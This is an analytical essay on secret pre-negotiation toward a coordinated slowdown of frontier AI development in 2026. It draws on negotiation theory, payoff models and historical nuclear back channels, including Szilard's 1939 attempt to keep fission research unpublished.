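# Confidential pre-negotiation over a coordinated AI slowdown

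## What confidential pre-negotiation is and why an AI slowdown raises the question

Pre-negotiation is the phase in which parties decide whether to negotiate, and if so about what, with whom and on what conditions. Much of it happens in private. A government that makes a public offer is embarrassed if its rival rejects it, and a leader who publicly accepts one can lose support at home before anyone knows whether the terms are tolerable. Governments have therefore often explored possible arms agreements through envoys, letters and intermediaries before their negotiators met.

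In 2026 a similar need arose in artificial intelligence. Senior people at the leading companies began to say that work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may have to slow down, and that no company can realistically do this alone. If they are right, someone has to find out what the other parties, including direct commercial competitors and China, would accept.

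The basic step in such an inquiry is a sounding, a confidential and non-binding approach to learn whether a rival would consider a deal. An envoy might ask what the other side would do if his own side postponed its next large training run. Because he has offered nothing, either side can later say that nobody made or authorised an offer. Diplomats call this protection deniability.

### The work that comes before the table

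In *Pre-Negotiation Phase* (1984), the American diplomat Harold Saunders argued that scholars had started their account of negotiation too late. He had worked on the Middle East at the National Security Council and the State Department, and he drew on the steps that led to the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. He described four stages in which parties define the problem, commit to a negotiated settlement, arrange the negotiation, and then negotiate. The first three may take more time and effort than the last. Saunders made the argument again in a 1985 *Negotiation Journal* article, "We need a larger theory of negotiation".

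The second stage in Saunders's account is the most relevant here. Before a party commits itself, he argued, it must conclude that the current situation serves it badly, that fair terms are within reach, and that the relative strength of the parties leaves room for such terms. A government can doubt any of these without opposing talks in principle. Disagreement at the first stage, over how to define the problem, can also block everything after it. At Camp David in 1978, Egypt, Israel and the United States agreed on a definition that centred on the Palestinian people. By the time Saunders wrote, the Israeli government and many others did not accept that definition, and he saw this disagreement as a major barrier to Israeli–Palestinian talks.

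In a 1989 essay on the phases and functions of pre-negotiation, the political scientist I. William Zartman wrote that the phase starts when a party considers negotiation as an option and lets the other side know. It ends when the parties agree to formal talks or when one of them drops the idea, so contacts that collapse also count as pre-negotiation.

Writers on the subject disagree about whether pre-negotiation deserves a separate name. Janice Gross Stein, who edited the standard collection, *Getting to the Table* (1989), treated it as a process of its own that sets the broad boundaries of later talks and identifies who will take part. One objection, raised in an essay at E-International Relations, is that these tasks are hard to tell apart from negotiation, since every negotiation needs them. That is fair for talks that go ahead. It is less convincing where the parties have not decided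 to talk and news of a contact could itself do damage, because a government may want information long before it is willing to be seen asking for it.

If pre-negotiation goes well, the parties decide whether to negotiate, and even a decision not to is useful. They agree on an agenda, and so to some extent on what to leave out. They also settle who will take part, which is not obvious in the AI case because a deal between two American companies does not bind a third that stayed out, and a deal between two governments depends on companies that neither government fully controls. They set ground rules on secrecy, the level of the representatives, and whether an idea that one side floats may later count against it. Each side also comes away with a rough estimate of the other's limits.

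In pre-negotiation the parties exchange questions and hypotheticals, whereas in negotiation proper they exchange proposals that they would have to honour if the other side accepted. The line between the two phases blurs when a hypothetical is detailed enough to be informative, because it is then close to a bid and an experienced counterpart will treat it as one.

### Kinds of channel

Track One is the usual name for official talks between governments, and Track Two for unofficial talks between experts or former officials. A back channel is secret communication between people who can speak for the principals, used alongside the official channel or in place of it. Secrecy alone does not make a back channel. Two retired generals who meet quietly at a conference are engaged in Track Two because neither can make commitments for a government.

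Choosing an instrument for these contacts mostly means trading authority against deniability. A direct envoy with known access to a leader carries considerable authority. He can also answer questions on the spot, which makes him the best instrument for exploring limits. But the contact is hard to deny once a journalist learns that a president's adviser flew somewhere. Leaders' letters carry even more authority and let a leader choose the exact words. However, exchanging letters is slow, and the rival keeps the text, so the writer can hardly disown it later.

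A third-party host helps conceal the talks because officials can have ordinary business with the host country. The host can also carry the first messages, so that neither rival has to approach the other directly, as Oman did for the United States and Iran. But the rivals then depend on a go-between that has its own interests and may, even with good intentions, make each side sound more flexible than it is. In Track Two, scientists and former officials can discuss ideas that a serving minister could not, and a government can truthfully say that they do not represent it. For the same reason, the other government cannot be sure that what it hears reflects policy. Track Two seems best suited to the first of Saunders's stages, defining the problem, and poorly suited to the second.

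Companies have no ambassadors, but their chief executives can talk to each other, safety staff who know one another from earlier jobs can keep in contact, and outside bodies can host discussions. Unlike governments, however, companies could break competition law by reaching a private understanding with rivals to hold back their products.

### What would slow down

A slowdown here means an agreed reduction in the pace at which developers advance AI capabilities. A pause is a slowdown to zero for a stated time and scope. Neither definition specifies which activity would be limited. A frontier model first goes through pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which it acquires its basic abilities from a large amount of data. After further training and testing, the company may use the model internally, including for research on the next model, well before releasing it to customers. A limit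 could apply at any of these stages, and the proposals of late 2026 apply at different ones.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wrote in his notes that smaller-scale internal research was continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model in research on improving the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggested a longer wait for the whole industry, which Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, puts at 60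 to 90 days, with a government power to block training or releases.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued instead for limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of humans, with safeguards in place before a developer crosses each successive threshold. An agreement on such a ceiling would require a measure of intelligence that all the rivals accept, whereas a waiting period requires a date on which training ended, which an inspector could in principle find in a company's records.

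Other people mean much less by "slowdown". In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of one. So an envoy who asked rivals only whether they favoured a slowdown could get sincere yeses from people who had different things in mind, such as a six-week slowdown, a permanent ceiling or a research programme.

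Anthropic's delay is a short, unilateral step that the company can end when it likes. It is not a slowdown by the definition above, because nobody else agreed to match it.

### Why it is hard to propose one first

The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. As Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes it, everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. The money at stake adds to this risk. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large stock-market listings when their leaders called for restraint in September, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the year.

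In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a private conversation achieves very little. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and hearing that the other is willing to slow down only makes racing more attractive. Changing the outcome would take verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other keeps an agreement, and some penalty for cheating. If each developer would instead prefer to slow down provided that the rest did too, they mostly lack assurance about each other, and a private conversation can provide some of it. The companies' public statements fit this second case better, but a company that meant to race would have reason to make the same statements, so they can't settle which case applies.

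A proposal to slow down can also look to a rival like an attempt to catch up if the proposer is behind, or to lock in the lead if it is ahead. Critics made both accusations in the autumn of 2026. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he attributed the demand for brakes to people who wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead, by his estimate at least a year. He told reporters, in remarks that appear in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that one does not open up to the other side when one is leading. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made the opposite complaint about Amodei, calling his plan "regulatory capture", a set of rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot.

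Trump's remarks also bear on Saunders's tests, because a leader who believes he is winning has not concluded that the present situation no longer serves him. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports the view of Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. He read the American position as an attempt to manage risks jointly while keeping the technological advantage. If he is right, Washington is willing to discuss accidents but not the pace of AI development, and the two governments have yet to agree that pace is the problem.

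Chief executives who call for restraint in public still have reason to sound each other out in private, because their public calls are mostly addressed to legislators and conditional on everyone else doing the same. A competitor can learn from these calls that Altman favours pacing, but not how many weeks of delay OpenAI would accept, which inspectors it would admit, or whether it would keep to an agreement if a Chinese company released a stronger model in the meantime.

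### The position in early December 2026

Company leaders are asking for a slower pace and Washington and Beijing are talking about AI risk, but by 3 December neither the companies nor the two governments had announced an agreement to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest American laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. They later signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which Ya Libnan found had produced no new laws and no real enforcement, and several renewed the call for a slower pace on 30 November. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes quiet contacts between the two governments in September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. That month the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping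 in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no detail of their content, timing or application. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a further understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained it. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said publicly that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

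### How the historical cases were chosen

Most of the evidence on how such soundings work comes from four earlier episodes. In the first, from 1939 to 1946, physicists tried to keep fission research unpublished and governments later tried to place atomic energy under international control. The others are the contacts that preceded the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, the secret channel between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin before the strategic arms agreements of 1972, and the talks between American and Iranian officials in Oman in 2012 and 2013.

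Each of the four cases concerns restraint in a dangerous technology between rivals who had reason to distrust one another. That test excludes many famous back channels, including Saunders's own example, in which Egypt and Israel bargained over land, security and recognition. Unlike territory, a weapons programme or a training run can advance while diplomats talk, so a party may fear, often with reason, that its rival is using the talks to gain time. The four cases also differ in ways that allow comparison. Scientists began the first and officials the other three, and only the last had a third country as host. The early attempts at restraint failed, while the later ones produced agreements, though narrower ones than some participants had wanted.

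The selection has weaknesses, starting with the fact that all four cases are nuclear and involve the United States. Nuclear restraint has mostly dealt with things that inspectors or instruments can detect, such as explosions, missile silos and enrichment plants, while much AI progress comes from software and research inside private firms. Historians also know most about the secret contacts that produced results, because participants in a success write memoirs and governments eventually release the papers. An approach that was politely refused may have left a single memorandum, or nothing. The four cases can therefore show how such contacts work and where they broke down, but they can't be used to estimate how often a first approach succeeds.

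## Why rivals sound each other out in secret

The two payoff tables below show exactly how a prisoner's dilemma differs from a mere lack of assurance. In both, developers A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and all the numbers are illustrative. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B slows down | B races |
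|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both developers slow down, each gets 3, compared with 1 if both race. But A does better by racing whether B slows down (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B.

The second table is an assurance game. It differs from the first only in that a developer who races alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because its leaders think a lead is worth little if it comes from a dangerous system.

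| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to do whatever B does. Suppose A thinks B will slow down with probability r. Slowing down is worth 3r to A, and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. A therefore slows down if r is above one half. Two developers who each put the other's chance of slowing down at 40 per cent will both race, although each would prefer that both slow down. If sounding each other out raises both estimates to 60 per cent, both will slow down.

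If r is the probability that the rival slows down, racing in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 1 + 4r and slowing down is worth 3r, so racing is better by 1 + r, whatever r is. Verification and a penalty could remove that advantage. If inspectors would catch a lone racer with probability d, and the penalty were F, racing alone would be worth 5 − dF. That is less than 3, the payoff when both slow down, once dF is greater than 2, so with an even chance of detection the penalty has to exceed 4. Rivals can start to discuss such a scheme in secret, but the payoffs only change once the inspectors and the penalty exist.

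### The cost of asking first

Rivals who would both gain from talks may still fail to start them, because each would prefer the other to ask. *Back Channel Negotiations and Dangerous Waiting* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2018) models this problem with the United States and North Korea in mind. In each round, each side either proposes talks or waits. If both propose, each gets 8 points. If only one proposes, it gets 6, because it has looked eager, and the other gets 10. If both wait, each loses a point to the danger of an accidental attack and they choose again, with future payoffs discounted by a tenth per round. Neither side can credibly promise to wait for ever. In the equilibrium that Mukharji and Zeckhauser consider most relevant, each side waits two times out of three, so the chance that anyone proposes in any round is only about 56 per cent.

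A back channel reduces the penalty for going first. Suppose secrecy halved that penalty, so that a lone proposer got 7 and the other side 9. By the same calculation, the chance of a proposal in each round would then be just under 80 per cent. The exact figures matter little, since the payoffs are invented and the equilibrium is unstable, but the example shows that a modest reduction in embarrassment can make talks considerably more likely.

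A leader who is deciding whether to make an approach can use a simpler rule, which is to approach the rival if

pV > qL + (1 − p)E

Here p is the chance that the rival is willing, V the gain from opening talks, q the chance of exposure, L the loss from exposure, and E the loss from showing eagerness to an unwilling rival. Suppose p = 0.3, V = 10, L = 5 and E = 2. The expected gain is 3. If the approach is secret and has a one-in-five chance of exposure, the expected loss is 1 + 1.4 = 2.4, so the approach is worth making. If it is public, q is 1 and the expected loss is 5 + 1.4 = 6.4, which exceeds the gain. The next table gives the expected gain minus the expected loss for other values of p and q.

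| Chance the rival is willing (p) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 1 (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

If the rival is 30 per cent likely to be willing, a secret approach is worthwhile only while the chance of exposure is below 32 per cent. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, a secret approach is worthwhile when the rival is more than 25 per cent likely to be willing, whereas a public approach needs about 58 per cent. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the proposer doubts that the rival will agree. A leader who is fairly sure of a yes can ask in public, and might prefer to if he wants the credit.

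The rule treats p and q as separate, but in practice they are linked. A rival who wants talks has a reason to keep the approach quiet, while one who has refused may see some benefit in publishing it. Suppose a willing rival would leak one time in ten and an unwilling rival half the time. With p at 0.3, the overall chance of exposure is 0.38, and the approach is no longer worth making. A proposer who judges a rival's discretion by earlier, friendlier dealings will probably underestimate q.

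An intermediary can reduce E. Mukharji and Zeckhauser compare this to a high school student who has a friend find out whether a classmate would accept an invitation to the prom. If the friend can ask as though the idea were his own, E is close to zero, and in the example an approach is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below 0.6. The seniority of the people involved affects q. The political scientists Katagiri and Min, writing about a possible meeting between Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un, warned that the higher the level at which talks start, the less likely they are to stay private and the more both leaders will posture.

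The size of L depends mostly on domestic politics. Leaders of parties in a violent conflict can lose their positions or even their lives for openly contacting the enemy, as Pruitt (2008) notes in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*. If a secret contact leaks, they can usually claim the report is wrong, the meeting was about something harmless, or the people involved had no authority. They can also keep making hostile speeches in the meantime. This helps protect them, but their rival then has to decide whether to believe the speeches or what they say in private.

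### Whether a private message proves anything

In the assurance game, private messages are hard to rely on. A developer that has already decided to race gets 2 if its rival slows down and only 1 if the rival races too, so it also wants the rival to believe in mutual restraint. Honest and dishonest developers therefore have reason to send the same message. If the sender can deny the message later, it is what economists call cheap talk, and the receiver learns almost nothing from it because the sender risked almost nothing by sending it.

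Patell and Guest (2026) apply this objection to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where they ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They argue that private diplomatic assurances are a standard case of cheap talk and are particularly weak when the stakes are this high. A government that means well today may have different leaders or aims by the time it has such a lead, and penalties that would deter it today may look trivial by then. Patell and Guest are concerned with how a country would use AI power, not how fast it develops AI. But a promise to slow down has a similar problem, because the temptation to break it increases as a decisive lead gets closer.

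The conventional remedy is to make the commitment in public. A leader who then backs out faces audience costs, meaning political punishment at home, and this prospect gives the rival some reassurance. Patell and Guest doubt that this would work well for AI, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. It is also unclear how often governments use this remedy, since Reiter (2025) argues that states generally avoid binding themselves and prefer flexible policies.

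Two replies defend private messages more directly. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both the leader who sends a threat and the leader who receives it have domestic audiences. A public threat is more credible because the sender would be punished at home for backing down, but it also makes giving way more humiliating for the receiver. A private threat is less credible but easier to give in to. Kurizaki found that it can be just as effective as a public one, and used the Alaska boundary dispute as an illustration. His point about the receiver applies to soundings too, since a government that would never be seen slowing down at a rival's request may be able to do so if the request stays secret. However, this does not explain why the government should believe that the rival will slow down as well.

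The second reply, from Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, explains why an enemy might believe a secret reassurance. She argues that leaders who face strong opposition at home can make such reassurances credible, because the enemy could damage them by publishing what they said and they could not prevent it. A leader who was only pretending would have less reason to take that risk. Yarhi-Milo tests the theory on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and on the secret talks in Norway between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which led to the Oslo accord of 1993.

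Yarhi-Milo's mechanism conflicts with deniability. The sender wants qL, the expected loss from exposure, to be small, but the receiver can only learn something from the message if qL is large enough to deter a bluffer. In the worked example qL is 1, so a bluffer who expected to gain much more than that by lulling his rival would send the message too. One way round this is to start with a deniable question and hand over something damaging only after the rival has shown interest. The sender also needs something to lose. A chief executive who has already called publicly for a slower pace risks little by repeating it privately to a competitor, but he would risk more by naming the delay his company would accept while investors are valuing the company.

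Some other research on whether talk alone can convey information applies poorly here. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argued that even private threats are informative, because a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, and a state that lacks resolve has reason to avoid that. Expressing interest in restraint doesn't carry the same risk, so the asker may learn more from a refusal than from a yes. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, are more hopeful about friendly statements. They argue that merely keeping up a cooperative front can reassure a rival, since hiding its real policy is a burden for a hostile state. For an AI company, this burden could be considerable. If it promised a delay and kept training, it would have to keep the secret from rivals who recruit its staff, or trust hundreds of employees not to talk.

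### What back channels gain and what they cost later

Wanis-St. John (2006) gives the most detailed account of how secrecy helps and then hurts in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, based on a study of the Israeli–Palestinian talks of the 1990s and interviews with negotiators on both sides. He argues that leaders use back channels to manage four uncertainties: what they will have to concede merely to enter talks, what spoilers (people or groups, inside or outside the talks, that act to wreck them) will do, what the other side really wants, and whether the effort will end in an embarrassing failure.

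A secret channel helps with all four. The parties can meet without first dropping their preconditions, and spoilers cannot mobilise against talks they do not know about. Back-channel negotiators also tend to be closer to the leader than ordinary diplomats, so they can depart from declared policy and say which demands are firm. The leader has not staked his reputation on the result. The Norwegian diplomat Jan Egeland, whom Pruitt quotes, estimated that the negotiators in Norway spent at least 90 per cent of their waking hours on real negotiation, while those in the public talks in Washington spent almost all their time blaming one another. Egeland was not a neutral observer, since his country hosted the secret talks, but the Washington talks had produced no agreement in two years.

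The secrecy caused problems later. The secret talks had excluded the Israeli army, and its leaders took a harder line when they joined the next round, according to a Palestinian negotiator whom Wanis-St. John interviewed. The Israeli negotiator Uri Savir admitted to a "detachment from public opinion". Both leaderships had made concessions without preparing their supporters for them, and settlers and Islamist militants, whom the talks had also excluded, mobilised against each new agreement. The leaders then had to either implement terms that their own side regarded as a betrayal or break their word to the other side. They responded with more secret talks, which left even less time to build public support.

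Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels produce early breakthroughs, then diminishing returns, and eventually negative ones. He offers this as a set of propositions for others to test. His evidence comes from a single conflict, during which there was violence and a change of government, so it is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the failure. Pruitt puts more of the blame on exclusion. In Northern Ireland the parties used back channels for nine years, partly to bring armed groups and their opponents into formal talks, and the 1998 agreement has mostly held. The Oslo talks, by contrast, took ten months and involved a narrow group throughout.

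Two cases aren't enough to settle the matter, but Pruitt's explanation of why Oslo failed seems more plausible to me, since both peace processes were secret but they differed in breadth.

The Israeli army's absence is probably the most useful detail for an AI slowdown. It is most dangerous to leave out the people who would have to carry out the agreement, such as the engineers who would halt a training run and the security officials who would admit inspectors. Northern Ireland's timetable is harder to copy, because a coalition that takes nine years to assemble would be ready many model generations too late.

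### Closed doors and the democratic objection

Advocates of democracy have long distrusted secret diplomacy because citizens cannot hold officials to account for agreements they know nothing about. After the secret treaties of the First World War, Woodrow Wilson called for open covenants, openly arrived at, and the founders of the League of Nations and later of the United Nations wrote rules meant to stop states from making secret agreements. The objection is especially strong for AI, where a private understanding could affect the safety, jobs and access to technology of people who have no representative in the negotiations.

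One reason for secrecy is that publicity can make negotiators less willing to compromise. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, accepts that openness makes it easier to hold officials accountable, but argues that negotiators whose constituents are watching have a reason to take uncompromising positions to prove their loyalty, which makes a breakdown more likely. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, describes a related problem in which negotiators want to look skilled, so the less able ones bargain more aggressively when their principals can watch the whole process. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that as formal meetings become public, negotiators have an incentive to move sensitive subjects to informal breaks.

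Another reply is that secret talks are different from secret agreements. Exploratory talks bind nobody, and if they lead to a deal, the government can publish the terms and let the legislature reject them. This is a good defence of a first approach, but it gets weaker as the contact goes on, because the people in the channel decide what the agenda leaves out, and the public may end up with a yes-or-no choice on a finished text. Pruitt counts it as an advantage that a leader can present opponents of negotiation with a fait accompli, which is what the democratic critic is worried about.

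There is evidence that secret talks do hurt outsiders. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, which examines trade flows in disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private consultations make settlement easier but also let the parties strike deals at the expense of other countries. Corredor and Anderson (2024), in *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust*, argue that secrecy and limited trust regularly keep women and their interests out of back-channel peace talks, because negotiators turn to people like themselves. Wanis-St. John advises negotiators to use secrecy early and gradually reduce it, while making a growing public effort to win support. That would answer much of the objection, as long as someone other than the negotiators can tell when the early period is over.

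### Ripeness and readiness

Even a well-protected approach can come at the wrong time. According to Zartman's theory of ripeness, the best-known account of timing, parties turn to negotiation when they find themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate, a painful deadlock that neither can escape by winning, and when both can see a possible way out. Ripeness depends on how the parties see their situation, so a deadlock that looks unbearable to outsiders may not be ripe.

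Pruitt's readiness theory extends the idea of ripeness, a moment that the parties share, by assessing each party's readiness separately and as a matter of degree. A party becomes readier as it finds the conflict more hopeless, damaging or risky, or as powerful third parties press it to stop. It must also be optimistic that talks will produce an acceptable agreement. In 1985 Nelson Mandela thought that military victory was distant if not impossible, and a courtesy visit from the justice minister while he was in hospital gave him some grounds for optimism. The South African government faced growing unrest and pressure from Western countries. Secret meetings began in 1986 and open negotiations in 1990. Pruitt explains the gap by arguing that parties need less readiness for a back channel than for public talks.

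Critics complain that scholars decide whether a moment was ripe only after seeing whether talks succeeded. O'Kane (2006), in *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, used the Northern Ireland peace process to argue that both the theory and the information needed to apply it are too subjective to support predictions. Connolly and Doyle, in *Ripe moments for Exiting Political Violence*, looked at three agreements from the same conflict and defended a refined version of the concept as still useful. Readiness theory is more specific about what to look for, but it is open to the same criticism. Pruitt lists eight conciliatory statements and actions that began in 1988 and led up to the Northern Ireland talks, but concedes that the violence sometimes made them hard to see at the time. An observer in 1989 would have had trouble telling them from gestures that did not lead to talks.

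This weakness matters less to someone considering a sounding than to someone who wants a forecast. In the inequality, p largely stands for the rival's readiness, and a leader can learn about that readiness by making an approach. A leader who insists on waiting until the moment is ripe has to judge the rival's private beliefs from speeches alone.

Readiness also fits an AI race better, because the developers are all advancing, not stalemated, and most of the harm they fear lies in the future. In Pruitt's theory, perceived risk can motivate a party that is not yet suffering. One side can also be much readier than the other, as seems likely when one of them believes it is winning. In Mukharji and Zeckhauser's model, both sides propose talks sooner when waiting is more harmful. If the same holds for AI, a serious accident could do more to start talks than any improvement in the channel, but only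 for governments or companies that saw it as a warning about their own systems too.

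## Restraint in atomic research, sought among physicists and between governments, 1939 to 1946

On 2 February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wrote privately to Frédéric Joliot, who led a competing team in Paris. A few weeks earlier physicists had learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Szilard warned Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous, particularly in the hands of certain governments, and that physicists should perhaps avoid publishing on the subject.

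Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, used interviews and the physicists' papers to reconstruct what followed. Szilard was asking for secrecy rather than a slowdown, so every team would have gone on experimenting. But he faced much the same problem as an AI developer who wants rivals to slow down, because he had to persuade competitors to give something up together and had no authority over any of them.

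### Szilard's approach to Paris

Szilard's letter only tentatively sounded Joliot out. It said that he might send a cable in a few weeks if he and his colleagues agreed on any steps, and that he was writing only so that Joliot would understand the cable. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered a firmer message, in which he told Joliot that there should be no publication if fission turned out to release neutrons.

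Two days after Szilard wrote, Enrico Fermi also sent Joliot's team a letter from New York. Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, where Szilard had found a place to work. He mentioned that he was studying fission but did not mention secrecy, an idea he had answered with "Nuts!" when Szilard raised it with him. The French could reasonably conclude that Szilard spoke only for himself and that Fermi would publish. No cable came, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

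The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority, and he asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper arrived, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise they would see his work without his seeing theirs.

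On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team whom he knew well. Laboratories would send papers to the journals as usual, so that scientists kept credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark so that none of them fell behind.

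Many people agreed. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. A team in Washington that had also been studying neutrons from uranium agreed to withhold its future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper, also joined. Niels Bohr, the senior Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he still drafted a letter asking his institute to withhold results.

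Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues could hardly imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented secrecy pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken press release did further damage by suggesting that the Washington team had already announced the French discovery, when the team had seen a different, harmless effect. The French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard corrected the mistake, and Joliot answered that he would publish now. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom Fermi and Szilard had asked to settle their dispute, then decided that secrecy was hopeless, without knowing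 how many people had agreed to it.

The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) appeared on 22 April. It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Weart writes that Szilard had come "within an inch of success", which is probably too generous, because two teams at Columbia and one in Paris had found the neutrons within weeks of one another, and German chemists had discovered fission. Joliot's consent would have gained some time. Few laboratories could do the experiment, and even a few months might have mattered in 1939. Weart also thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Szilard's terms were sound by the end of March, but the people who proposed them could not speak on behalf of the laboratories that would have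 to follow them.

### Breit's committee and what the silence revealed

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while American journals kept printing papers about it. Szilard hoped a new government committee on uranium would impose secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its rare meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves, and the government took no further action on secrecy.

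Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design, and he tried to persuade his colleagues one at a time. He wanted Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram eventually asked him to comply. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Szilard also asked the committee to consider extra pay for young physicists, who would sacrifice their reputations by not publishing.

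This piecemeal approach left gaps. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists describing the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection to fission. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, closed the gap. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. His committee discussed each paper by mail, cleared the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The censorship was complete within a few weeks.

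Breit had several advantages over Szilard. He needed the consent of a few editors instead of every laboratory, he could write in the name of a national institution, and the French army was collapsing as he wrote. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Breit also did not need anyone abroad to agree. His success shows that scientists on one side can organise to withhold their own results, which is much easier than getting a rival to join in.

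The silence also revealed that secret work was under way. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He correctly inferred that they were working on a secret weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, as David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). The letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the British project since the autumn of 1941.

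### Bohr's appeal and the refusal at Hyde Park

By 1944 Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark and was helping the Anglo-American bomb project. He thought the two governments should tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the bomb, and open talks on international control. He put this to Winston Churchill in May and to Franklin Roosevelt in August. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that his July memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and a "guarantee of common security" but gave no details of verification or of what would happen to existing plants.

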